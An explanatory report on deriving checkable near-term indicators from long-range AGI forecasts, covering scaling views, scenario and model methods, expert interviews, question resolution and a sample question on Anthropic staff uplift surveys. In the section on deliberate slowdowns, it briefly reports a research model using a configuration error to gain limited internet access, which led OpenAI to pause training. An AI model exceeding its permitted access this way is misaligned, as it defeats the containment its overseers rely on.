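# Deriving checkable near-term indicators from long-range AGI date forecasts

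## Why a distant AGI date cannot be checked directly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms publish estimates of when such a system will arrive. A careful estimate is a probability distribution over years. People usually quote its median, or headline date, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

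A forecaster whose headline date for AGI is 2028 would give a government very different advice today from one whose date is 2050, but nobody can yet score either forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, points out that no AGI forecast has ever resolved, meaning that no outcome has shown one to be right or wrong. (Language models drafted most of the review; the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Older AI forecasts are a poor substitute for that missing record. In an analysis of 95 of them cited by the review, experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from predictions that had already failed. A good record on short-term, well-specified questions doesn't guarantee a good record on AGI dates either.

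If two years of waiting end with no AGI by the close of 2028, that is only weak evidence for a 2050 median over a 2028 median. The forecaster with the 2028 median gave this outcome even odds, since half of her probability was on later years. The forecaster with the 2050 median thought it nearly certain, so the outcome is only about twice as probable on his forecast as on hers.

Some AGI predictions cannot be checked even when the predicted year arrives, because they are not precise enough. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction comes without a definition of AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions (last year's ten had two hits, five partial hits and three misses), but he has given no rule for grading this one.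 In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a precise version of that claim before putting its probability at about 6%. The essay also calls it unfortunate that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions.

People can test a long-range AGI forecast sooner by checking its intermediate predictions, because the reasoning that leads someone to 2028 usually implies something about 2027 too. An indicator is a quantity or event that bears on the forecast AGI date and that people can observe within about three years.

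### Dates and definitions

Headline AGI dates circulating in 2026 range from about 2028 to mid-century and beyond, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports some of the later dates, from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records on short-range questions) surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. To meet the survey's high bar, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

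The date is also conditional, which people tend to omit when they quote it. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median was 80%), and then gave a year on the assumption that this happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the unconditional chance would pass 50% in the later 2050s.

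Forecast dates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, assuming that science continues undisrupted. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. A good part of this 69-year gap looks like an effect of how the question was framed, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment, but "automatable" refers to what is feasible.

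The community median on the forecasting platform Metaculus is much earlier, at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. A platform needs rules that an administrator can apply, which narrows the definition of AGI being forecast. Sarma and colleagues judge that Metaculus's rules set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI.

The earliest of these dates is for a milestone short of AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030, and an August update moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with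 no government slowing it. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it later than the automated coder.

Someone could consistently accept mid-2028 for the automated coder and 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, provided she thinks two decades could separate a machine that writes all the code from one that beats a good professional in every office job. Many people find that absurd, and they disagree with her about how AI progress works.

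Different definitions of AGI don't fully explain why forecasts disagree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his standard as the full range of human cognitive abilities, with a proposed test in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 must derive general relativity by itself. This standard is harder to meet than Metaculus's, yet his date is earlier. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

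### Two forms of the scaling hypothesis

Much of what remains is a disagreement about scaling. A language model's error on its training task, called the loss, falls in a regular way as developers add computing power ("compute") and data. The relationship is a power law. With L for the loss, C for compute, and a and b constants,

L = a · C^(−b)

so each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, a doubling would cut the loss by about 3.4%, whatever the starting point. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of compute in frontier training runs at four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is between two and two and a half doublings annually.

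The scaling law describes loss, not whether lowering it will eventually produce general intelligence. The scaling hypothesis addresses that question and has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that present methods will lead to AGI, given more compute, more data and incremental improvements. The weak form holds that scale will remain a powerful source of capability, but that general ability also requires something else, such as a new architecture or a way of learning from experience.

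Supporters of the strong form argue that the scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, that nobody has a principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular size, and that the breadth of what large models can do suggests they are learning something general. Critics reply that high-quality human text is finite (one estimate is that developers will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032) and that models do poorly on problems unlike their training data. Synthetic data may make up for the shortage of text. The study Sarma and colleagues cite on unfamiliar problems dates from 2024, several generations of models ago, so it is weaker evidence now. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Better benchmark scores alone would not settle the dispute, because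 both sides expect them.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small online survey in which the outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI paper authors in early October. Of these, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. In the same survey, 22.3% said AGI already exists, so the sample may be unusual, the definition of AGI loose, or both.

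### Four views of AI progress

On the compounding view, AI speeds up AI research enough that progress accelerates, so AGI is near. The AI Futures Project has built a quantitative model of this feedback loop. AI tools raise the output of a company's programmers and researchers, who then improve the algorithms faster. The next model is more capable and raises their output again. In the project's August update, the speedup from AI grows roughly exponentially while the automated coder is far off, and faster than exponentially as it gets close.

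Even people who study the loop disagree about how far AI might accelerate its own development. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey on this question with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the median probability they gave that six years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace will fit into two was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The sample was small, but interviews have also found disagreement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, among 25 leading researchers interviewed, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies, who see more of the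 evidence but also have more incentive to believe in it.

On the steady-scaling view, more compute, data and research keep raising capability at roughly the present rate, without a runaway feedback loop. The writer Benjamin Todd reasoned largely in this way in March 2025. He recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he argued the existing drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and that he published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. He now thinks about half of those figures were too slow, and regrets giving further acceleration too little weight.

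*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for steady progress. Experienced workers evaluated AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025, and the gains were broad and continuous. If the trend holds, models will do most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But a compounding process also looks smooth in its early years, so these results are stronger evidence against sudden jumps in capability than against the loop.

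The two camps disagree mainly about what automation inside AI companies means. People who expect compounding progress see a growing share of AI research done by AI as the start of the feedback loop. Sarma and colleagues describe the other reading, in which improvements get harder to find and the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

The missing-ingredient view is that scaling present methods will not produce general ability without new ideas. Its best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that models that work by predicting the next piece of text cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. He proposes a different design that would learn abstract representations by observing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more pessimistic,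 and doubts both the current designs and how far deep learning can ultimately go.

This view does not imply a late date. LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail, and a decade from then is 2034, well before 2050. Hassabis also has a list of missing pieces, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives as continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning. He evidently expects researchers to find them soon.

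On the slow-diffusion view, AI's adoption and economic effects take decades, however fast its capabilities improve. Sarma and colleagues associate this view with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in 2025. The reasons also applied to older technologies: firms have to reorganise and satisfy regulators and insurers, and physical industries need new equipment. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Opponents answer that software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and that a sufficiently capable AI could help firms adopt it.

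Sarma and colleagues instead describe three archetypes (the scaling maximalist, the paradigm shift advocate and the economic skeptic) and trace them to three cruxes, questions where a different answer gives a different timeline. The capability crux is whether present methods suffice, the takeoff crux is how fast capability grows once AI reaches human level on key tasks, and the diffusion crux is how quickly achieved capability changes the economy. The four views correspond roughly to these cruxes as follows.

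| View | Capability crux | Takeoff crux | Diffusion crux | Nearest RAND archetype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Present methods suffice, or AI finds what they lack | Progress accelerates | Open | Scaling maximalist |
| Steady scaling | Present methods keep delivering | Bottlenecks hold the pace down | Open | None of its own |
| Missing ingredient | Present methods fall short | Too early to ask | Open | Paradigm shift advocate |
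| Slow diffusion | Open | Open | Slow | Economic skeptic |

The steady scaling row is awkward because RAND's scaling maximalist believes both that present methods suffice and that AI-driven research will compress the takeoff. These two views make different predictions for 2027 and 2028, so keeping them separate is more useful for finding indicators.

The "open" entries show which views are compatible. Slow diffusion is a claim about the economy and the other three are claims about capability, so it can be combined with any of them. Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and unremarkable GDP figures in 2035. Compounding and steady scaling exclude each other because they give different rates for the same quantity. The missing-ingredient view is harder to classify because capability could climb steadily for several more years and then stall short of AGI. Until the stall, its holders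 and the steady scalers would agree about nearly every measurement. The view is also compatible with compounding if automated researchers can discover the missing idea, though some critics hold that current systems cannot invent the architectures that would replace them.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful only if rival views predict different values for it and its value gives evidence about the forecast AGI date.

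National output and employment currently fail the first condition because Todd and most other forecasters, whatever they thought about AGI, expected no large effects by now, and none have appeared. User counts fail the second. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which counts against forecasts of slow uptake but is almost no help in predicting when a machine will match a professional in every occupation.

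An indicator can also seem more informative than it is. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit any long timeline if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. That much automation bears on the date, but someone who expects steady scaling can accept it as what is needed to keep progress from slowing. It therefore distinguishes the views only if someone also measures whether progress has sped up. A likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is on one view than on another, measures how well the result distinguishes them.

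To link a possible result to the headline date, one can ask forecasters how much it would change their estimates. The pilot survey asked this about AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long research projects. Bengio and colleagues report that the forecasters' probability of six years' progress in two would then rise to 18%. This figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. If so, this one observable result would more than double the superforecasters' estimate.

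## Getting near-term predictions out of a long-range forecast

Forecasters who give a date for AGI rarely list what they expect to see next year. The best way to work out that list depends on how they arrived at the date. A forecaster who pictures the future as a series of events can write them down with dates and numbers. One who is torn between two futures can describe both and look for where they differ. One who used a model can use it to calculate a value for next March. A forecaster who relies on judgement can usually tell an interviewer what would change her mind.

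All of this produces predictions, but opponents would rarely agree on how to settle them without further work. Even careful organisations have made mistakes in that work.

### One dated scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to write out a short timeline in advance. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, period by period, as the company automates its own research. In the group's August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the method: write a detailed trajectory, wait, see whether events are roughly following it, and then adjust the forecast to be faster or slower. Near-term predictions come from the writing stage, which goes like this:

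1. Fix the milestone and the month in which it arrives.
2. Divide the time until then into periods of a few months, and write what has to happen in each period for the next one to be possible.
3. Put a number on every quantity the story depends on, such as computing power, revenue or the speedup from AI tools.
4. Go back through the text and copy out every statement an outsider could check.

The statements can be very specific. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power and models roughly six months behind OpenBrain's. Writing a single story also forces the forecaster to keep the numbers consistent. Someone who predicts a twentyfold speedup in 2028 has to explain what chips the AIs are running on in 2027 and who paid for them.

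Lifland and colleagues have since run into two difficulties that other scenario writers could avoid. They predicted that AI would become more prominent in the public mind, and tied the prediction to one survey. AI seems to them much more prominent than a year ago, but the survey results haven't changed. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, so part of the later shortfall comes from overestimating the speedup in 2025. It helps to write today's value of each quantity, and its source, next to the forecast values.

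A scenario can also differ from its authors' own forecasts. Around the time of *AI 2027*, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. His forecast is therefore not refuted if events lag behind the scenario, and the authors now estimate that they are moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its speed. A forecaster who expects the milestone to take twice as long as the scenario allows can stretch the timetable, so that the scenario's figure for month 12 becomes the forecast for month 24. This assumes that everything slows down in proportion, which is doubtful, since a chip factory takes just as long to build when AI progress is slower.

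Writing a scenario takes a lot of work, and checking its predictions afterwards takes more. This method suits a group that already has a detailed view and is willing to be publicly wrong about many of the details. Someone who only has a rough sense that AGI is about ten years away will end up inventing most of the numbers.

### A fast scenario and a slow one

In January 2025 the writer Steve Newman described the slowest path to AGI he could argue for and the fastest he could take seriously, then compared them to find signs that outsiders could watch for. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. On his slow path, AI in 2035 is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the world is otherwise recognisable. On the fast path, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

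| What to watch | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | A smaller gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | A broad advance on that scale, preferably by the end of 2025 |
| Reasoning models | Gains stay in maths, code and other tasks with clear answers | Gains spread to tasks without clear answers |
| AI agents | Results still mostly poor past 2030 | Wide adoption in 2026 |
| Data-centre spending | Possibly a temporary pullback | Continued geometric growth |
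| Major new techniques | One every few years | At least one a year |

Newman also set a timetable for his indicators. If AGI was only a few years off, there should be major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Without a timetable, a believer in the fast path could keep saying that the evidence would come next year.

Newman thought the most important difference was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it. Outsiders can now see part of it, because Anthropic publishes surveys of its staff. On Newman's slow path, AI speeds up the people searching for breakthroughs by at most a factor of two. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI already speeds up AI research labour by 1.7x. This is one person's rough figure, and it covers research labour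 in general rather than the search for breakthroughs, but it is already close to the slow path's limit with nine years to go.

The main weakness of comparing two scenarios is that each combines several beliefs. Newman's slow path combines the missing-ingredient view with slow diffusion, and his fast path is the compounding view. Neither represents the steady-scaling view. If agents spread widely in 2026 while progress kept to its old rate, both scenarios would be wrong, and the comparison wouldn't show which way to move the date. Newman saw part of this problem. He warned that inertia and regulation could slow adoption without revealing much about progress towards AGI, unless they also slowed AI development itself. A cleaner comparison changes one belief at a time, for instance by keeping adoption equally slow in both scenarios and varying only the research feedback.

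Many of the signs are also vague. One of Newman's was whether a new reasoning model would consistently impress people, and two readers could disagree about that indefinitely. But one person can carry out the procedure without a forecasting model or a panel, and it's a good way for two people who disagree to find out what they disagree about.

### A model run forward

Forecasters who have a quantitative model can get near-term predictions from it without writing a narrative scenario. They start the model from today's values, confirm that it reproduces their forecast AGI date, and record its outputs for six, twelve and twenty-four months ahead. They then rerun it with different values for the disputed inputs. The best candidates for indicators are outputs that change a lot between runs and that somebody will measure.

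The simplest of the AI Futures Project's models makes a good worked example. It predicts when the automated coder will arrive from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a stated kind of work, in this case coding at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 2x means the same work in half the time, and 1x means that AI is no help at all. The part of the speed that AI adds is therefore the uplift minus 1, and the model assumes that this part doubles at a fixed interval. With U0 for today's uplift, U(t) for uplift after t months and d for the doubling time in months,

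U(t) − 1 = (U0 − 1) · 2^(t/d)

To find when uplift reaches a threshold U*, put U* in place of U(t), divide both sides by (U0 − 1), take the logarithm to base 2 and multiply by d:

months to threshold = d · log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

Suppose uplift is 2x today and the threshold is 10x. The part of the uplift above 1x has to grow from 1 to 9, which takes about 3.17 doublings. That is 16 months if the doubling time is five months, and 32 months if it is ten. After five months, uplift would be 3x under the shorter doubling time and about 2.4x under the longer one, so we can check which is right without waiting for the threshold.

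| Starting from 2x | Doubling time 5 months | Doubling time 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift after 5 months | 3.0x | 2.4x |
| Uplift after 12 months | 6.3x | 3.3x |
| Months to 10x | 16 | 32 |
| Months to 20x | 21 | 42 |

An early reading would have to distinguish 3x from 2.4x, and few studies of uplift are that precise. After a year, the predicted values differ by nearly a factor of two. Waiting delays the answer, but with today's crude measurements, twelve months looks like the better choice.

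Kokotajlo's own medians are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x for the automated coder. With these, the formula gives 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028, the date in the post. The group's full model puts the threshold at 32x. The group thinks the true figure is a little lower, because AIs could take over coding while still doing some of it less efficiently than people, a possibility the model ignores. The choice of threshold makes little difference to the date, because going from 20x to 32x takes less than one extra doubling and adds less than four months.

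The starting value matters much more. With a five-month doubling time, the automated coder is 13 months away if uplift is already 4x, the average in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey, but 44 months away if uplift is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound. The first priority is therefore to measure current uplift more accurately.

The formula also runs backwards. Two readings of uplift, U1 and U2, taken m months apart, give the doubling time:

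d = m / log2((U2 − 1)/(U1 − 1))

In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimates of how much AI helps them rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the company's latest model was above its long-run trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who feel progress is slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the doubling time is still right if they always exaggerate the part above 1x by the same factor, because that factor cancels out of the ratio. If the exaggeration is growing, the calculated doubling time is too short.

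Early values cannot test the most dramatic part of the forecast, the faster-than-exponential growth close to the automated coder. A reading of 6x in August 2027 would be good evidence for a doubling time of five months rather than ten, but poor evidence about whether growth will later become faster than exponential. Testing that would require at least three readings, to see whether the doubling time is shrinking.

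Running an existing model takes little effort, and the AI Futures Project's is on a public website. Building one takes a lot of work, and its builders can discover mistakes only later. Until this summer, the group's model left out the time needed to retrain an AI after someone discovers a better algorithm. Lifland still moves his dates later than the model's to allow for such errors. The procedure suits people who accept the same equation but dispute the numbers in it. It helps little in understanding someone like LeCun, who thinks an idea is missing and so would reject the equation.

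### Interviews

Many experts have no model or scenario to derive near-term predictions from, so someone has to interview them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe an interview method they developed at the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The long-range outcome in their study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, but the same interview works for "AGI by 2035".

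A conditional tree is a diagram of a forecast. It branches on whether some event happens by a set date, may branch again on later events, and ends with the probability of the distant outcome along each path. Interviewers met participants one at a time for about an hour and drew the tree as they went:

1. Explain the tree and the aim of the exercise (5 minutes). The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.
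2. Ask for the probability of the distant outcome, without probing the reasons, and then for the main forces behind it (5 to 10 minutes).
3. Ask what could happen by the first date that would raise this probability a lot and is at least 10% likely. Read the ideas back, have the participant pick or combine the best, get more detail, and ask for the new probability if the event happens (15 to 20 minutes).
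4. Repeat for two later dates (10 to 15 minutes each).
5. Ask who has influenced the participant, and whom she disagrees with but respects (5 minutes).

Someone who only wants indicators for the next three years can stop after the first date and use the remaining time to derive more events from it.

The researchers say they should also have asked how likely each event was, and their recommended script now includes that question. Without that probability, nobody can work out what the forecast should be if the event doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and says this would rise to 50% if some event occurred by 2028. If she thinks the event is 40% likely, the futures where it happens contribute 20 of her 30 percentage points (40% of 50%). The other 10 must come from the remaining 60% of futures, so her forecast if the event doesn't happen must be about 17%. The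 same arithmetic exposes impossible answers. If she had said 80% instead of 50%, the futures with the event would have contributed 32 points, more than her whole forecast. When McCaslin and colleagues later surveyed forecasters with the finished questions, the software checked for such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them.

The team also learned some practical lessons. They started with 2030, 2050 and 2070 as the fixed dates. These dates worked badly for people who expected rapid progress, and some interviews yielded less useful material, so the team began letting participants choose the dates. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones, and the 10% floor may have encouraged people to stay near 10%. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, would not stick to the format, and the team sometimes couldn't turn what they said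 into questions. The best interviewers said little, didn't fill silences and wrote up their notes within an hour.

The choice of interviewees also matters. The team recruited through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. It included the three superforecasters to add some skepticism. A project on AGI dates would need to interview people who hold each of the four views, or its list would contain only the indicators that one side finds interesting.

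The exercise produced 75 questions, and superforecasters later rated those resolving by 2030 as nine times more informative, on average, than popular questions on forecasting platforms. But it took a lot of labour, so McCaslin and colleagues now recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and keeping the full process for topics important enough to justify the work. The great advantage of this process over the other procedures is that the forecaster tells you directly how much she would change her forecast.

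### Writing a question that resolves

Experts are good at identifying what matters but often poor at defining it, so McCaslin and colleagues kept detailed definitions out of the interviews. A team of question writers worked them out later from the interview notes. The team included the three interviewers, and each had the final say on questions from their own interviews. Following a template, a writer first drafted several ways to define an expert's idea, then considered how much of the idea each draft captured, how concisely it did so, how clear-cut the answer would be, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind.

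The template also called for hypothetical false positives and false negatives, which is the part most worth copying. A false positive is a case where the question would resolve yes although what the expert had in mind has not happened. A false negative is the reverse. Inventing a few of each takes minutes and exposes most of the flaws in the question.

The institute's questions show why the exercise is necessary. One expert was looking for a doubling of the economic growth rate due to AI. The final question required real GDP in the US or the EU to exceed its previous peak by 15% in a single year, and software and information services to pass 15% of US GDP. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, the expert's condition would be met, but the question would resolve no.

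Another expert suggested that AI might be autonomously buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year. The resulting question could resolve yes if a single senior executive at a large company stated that AI handles 40% of the company's purchasing. An executive with a product to promote could therefore make the question resolve yes just by making that statement.

Questions about the first time an AI does something are especially prone to false positives. A question about the first published book by a computer would have resolved in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, by a program called Racter, came out largely as a curiosity. A question about the share of open software bugs that AI can fix is prone to false negatives. As soon as AI can fix a kind of bug, people use it to do so, which leaves open the bugs it can't fix.

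A question that avoids these problems has to specify what will be measured, the threshold, the date, the source, who decides disputed cases and what would void it. One example is the institute's question on revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. The expert's idea was that revenue would double every two years through 2030. The question writers required revenue to at least double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to at least one of four named market-research firms. That supplies a source, but seven years don't divide evenly into two-year periods, and it is unclear whether overlapping periods count or what happens if a firm changes its definition of deep learning. And because a yes from any one firm is enough, the definition most favorable to a yes decides the outcome.

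The threshold should fall between the values that the rival views predict. The institute's writers also moved thresholds, or dropped conditions, when one answer was close to certain, because people learn little from an outcome they all expected. Joining conditions with "and" narrows a question, which is useful when several weak signs would together make a strong one, while joining them with "or" broadens it. One of the institute's questions asked whether deep learning would hit a wall, and it could resolve yes if private AI investment fell below its 2018 level. An ordinary financial crash might cause that drop whether or not deep learning had hit a wall.

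Results are published after they are measured, so a question can specify the month of measurement and allow a few more months for publication.

### A survey question that misled

Respondents can also misread a question that seems clear to its writers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. One of the 18 questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The report stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

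The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match, so the experts were predicting shares of panelists, not the probability of each scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared treating these shares as probabilities to reading a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that she will win.

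The pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the readings are. Suppose a panelist believes rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, weighted by probability:

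0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If the institute had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been the median, 20%. She could therefore report the same belief as 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on how she read the question and how much she knew about scoring rules. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

The institute chose the odd wording because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario has come true, while a vote by the panel gives it a fixed answer for scoring forecasts and rewarding accuracy. Murphy also defended the scenario question as one item in a portfolio, most of which is easier to resolve. The critics accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but titotal recommended asking separately for the panelist's own probability and for her forecast of what the panel will say. This would have given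 the institute both numbers and added only one line to the survey. In early December 2025 the institute corrected the wording in the report and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Both now describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

Bouchard also objected that the survey had no scenario in which AI stagnates, and the correction does not address this. Even the "slow" scenario assumes that AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song as good as a major label's. It may therefore have pulled sceptical respondents' answers upwards. Murphy replied that the "best matching" wording covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both could be right. Only a second version of the survey with a stagnation scenario would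 show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

Most LEAP questions are less troublesome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one from late 2025 about the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026. Respondents' forecasts can be badly wrong, but they are unlikely to interpret the question differently from one another.

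### Allowing for deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project first said explicitly in August that its dates assume development at full speed. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors assumed that they didn't.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. If an indicator is lower than forecast after a pause like this, the forecaster can say that her condition wasn't met, but her opponent can call that an excuse. To avoid this dispute, they need to agree beforehand on how much slowing would void the question.

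The uplift formula can be used to choose the limit on pauses. A forecaster who assumes a five-month doubling time expects uplift to rise from 2x to 6.3x over an uninterrupted year. If uplift does not grow during a pause, a one-month pause lowers the expected figure to 5.6x, still far above the 3.3x expected with a ten-month doubling time. A six-month pause lowers it to the same 3.3x, so the result cannot show which forecaster was right. Real pauses would lower uplift by less than this, because staff keep using the models they already have. A short pause should therefore not void a question, and a limit of two or three months in total seems about right for a one-year question.

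The clause should also specify whose decision counts. The AI Futures Project gives the example of government intervention, but a company that voluntarily stops training is also not going as fast as it could. Outsiders did not learn that OpenAI had resumed until three weeks later, so whoever resolves the question should use the dates a company eventually discloses.

If forecasters void every question that a pause interrupts, their record will make fast progress look rarer than it was. Companies are more likely to stop training when their models have become capable enough to frighten them, which is also when the compounding view is most likely to be right, so the remaining questions will come disproportionately from slower periods. Forecasters should publish the measured value even when they void a question, so that others can adjust for the pause themselves.

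### An example question

The question below tests the doubling time in the AI Futures Project's uplift model, using Anthropic's staff survey because the company has already run it more than once. The 4x that staff reported in April 2026 probably overstates true uplift, but a constant exaggeration would not affect the growth rate. Starting from 4x, a five-month doubling time gives 17x to 22x between April and June 2027, and a ten-month doubling time gives 8x or 9x. A threshold of 12x separates these ranges. With a five-month doubling time, reported uplift would pass 12x after a little over nine months, leaving room for about two and a half months of pauses before April 2027.

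A false positive would most likely come from staff exaggerating more in 2027 than in 2026, which no wording can prevent. False negatives are most likely if the questionnaire caps answers too low, a case the voiding clause covers.

> Will Anthropic's staff report an average speedup of at least 12x from AI in spring 2027? The average is the geometric mean of the speedups that staff report from using AI in their work, in an internal survey that asks the question in the same way as Anthropic's April 2026 survey, where the result was 4x. The question resolves yes if the result of the first such survey that Anthropic conducts between 1 April and 30 June 2027 is 12.0x or more, and no if it is less. The source is any document that Anthropic publishes by 30 September 2027. If two documents disagree, the later one counts. If Anthropic changes the wording, or publishes a median or a range instead of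 the geometric mean, three judges decide by majority whether the result is clearly above or clearly below 12x. Each side appoints one judge, and those two appoint the third. The question is void if Anthropic publishes no such result by the deadline, if the survey does not permit answers above 12x, or if the judges cannot decide. It is also void if Anthropic suspends training of its most capable models for more than 75 days in total between 1 May 2026 and the start of the survey, whether by choice or on a government's orders. Pauses at other companies do not count. If a suspension voids the question, the organisers still publish the survey result beside it.

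## Measuring how well an indicator separates rival views

The 12x threshold in the question about Anthropic's staff survey falls between the results that two forecasters expect. How much the answer should change anyone's mind also depends on how sure each forecaster is and how noisy the survey is, and the likelihood ratio accounts for both. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two further measures, value of information and value of discrimination, to predict how much a result will change the forecasters' views.

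### Evidence that fits every view

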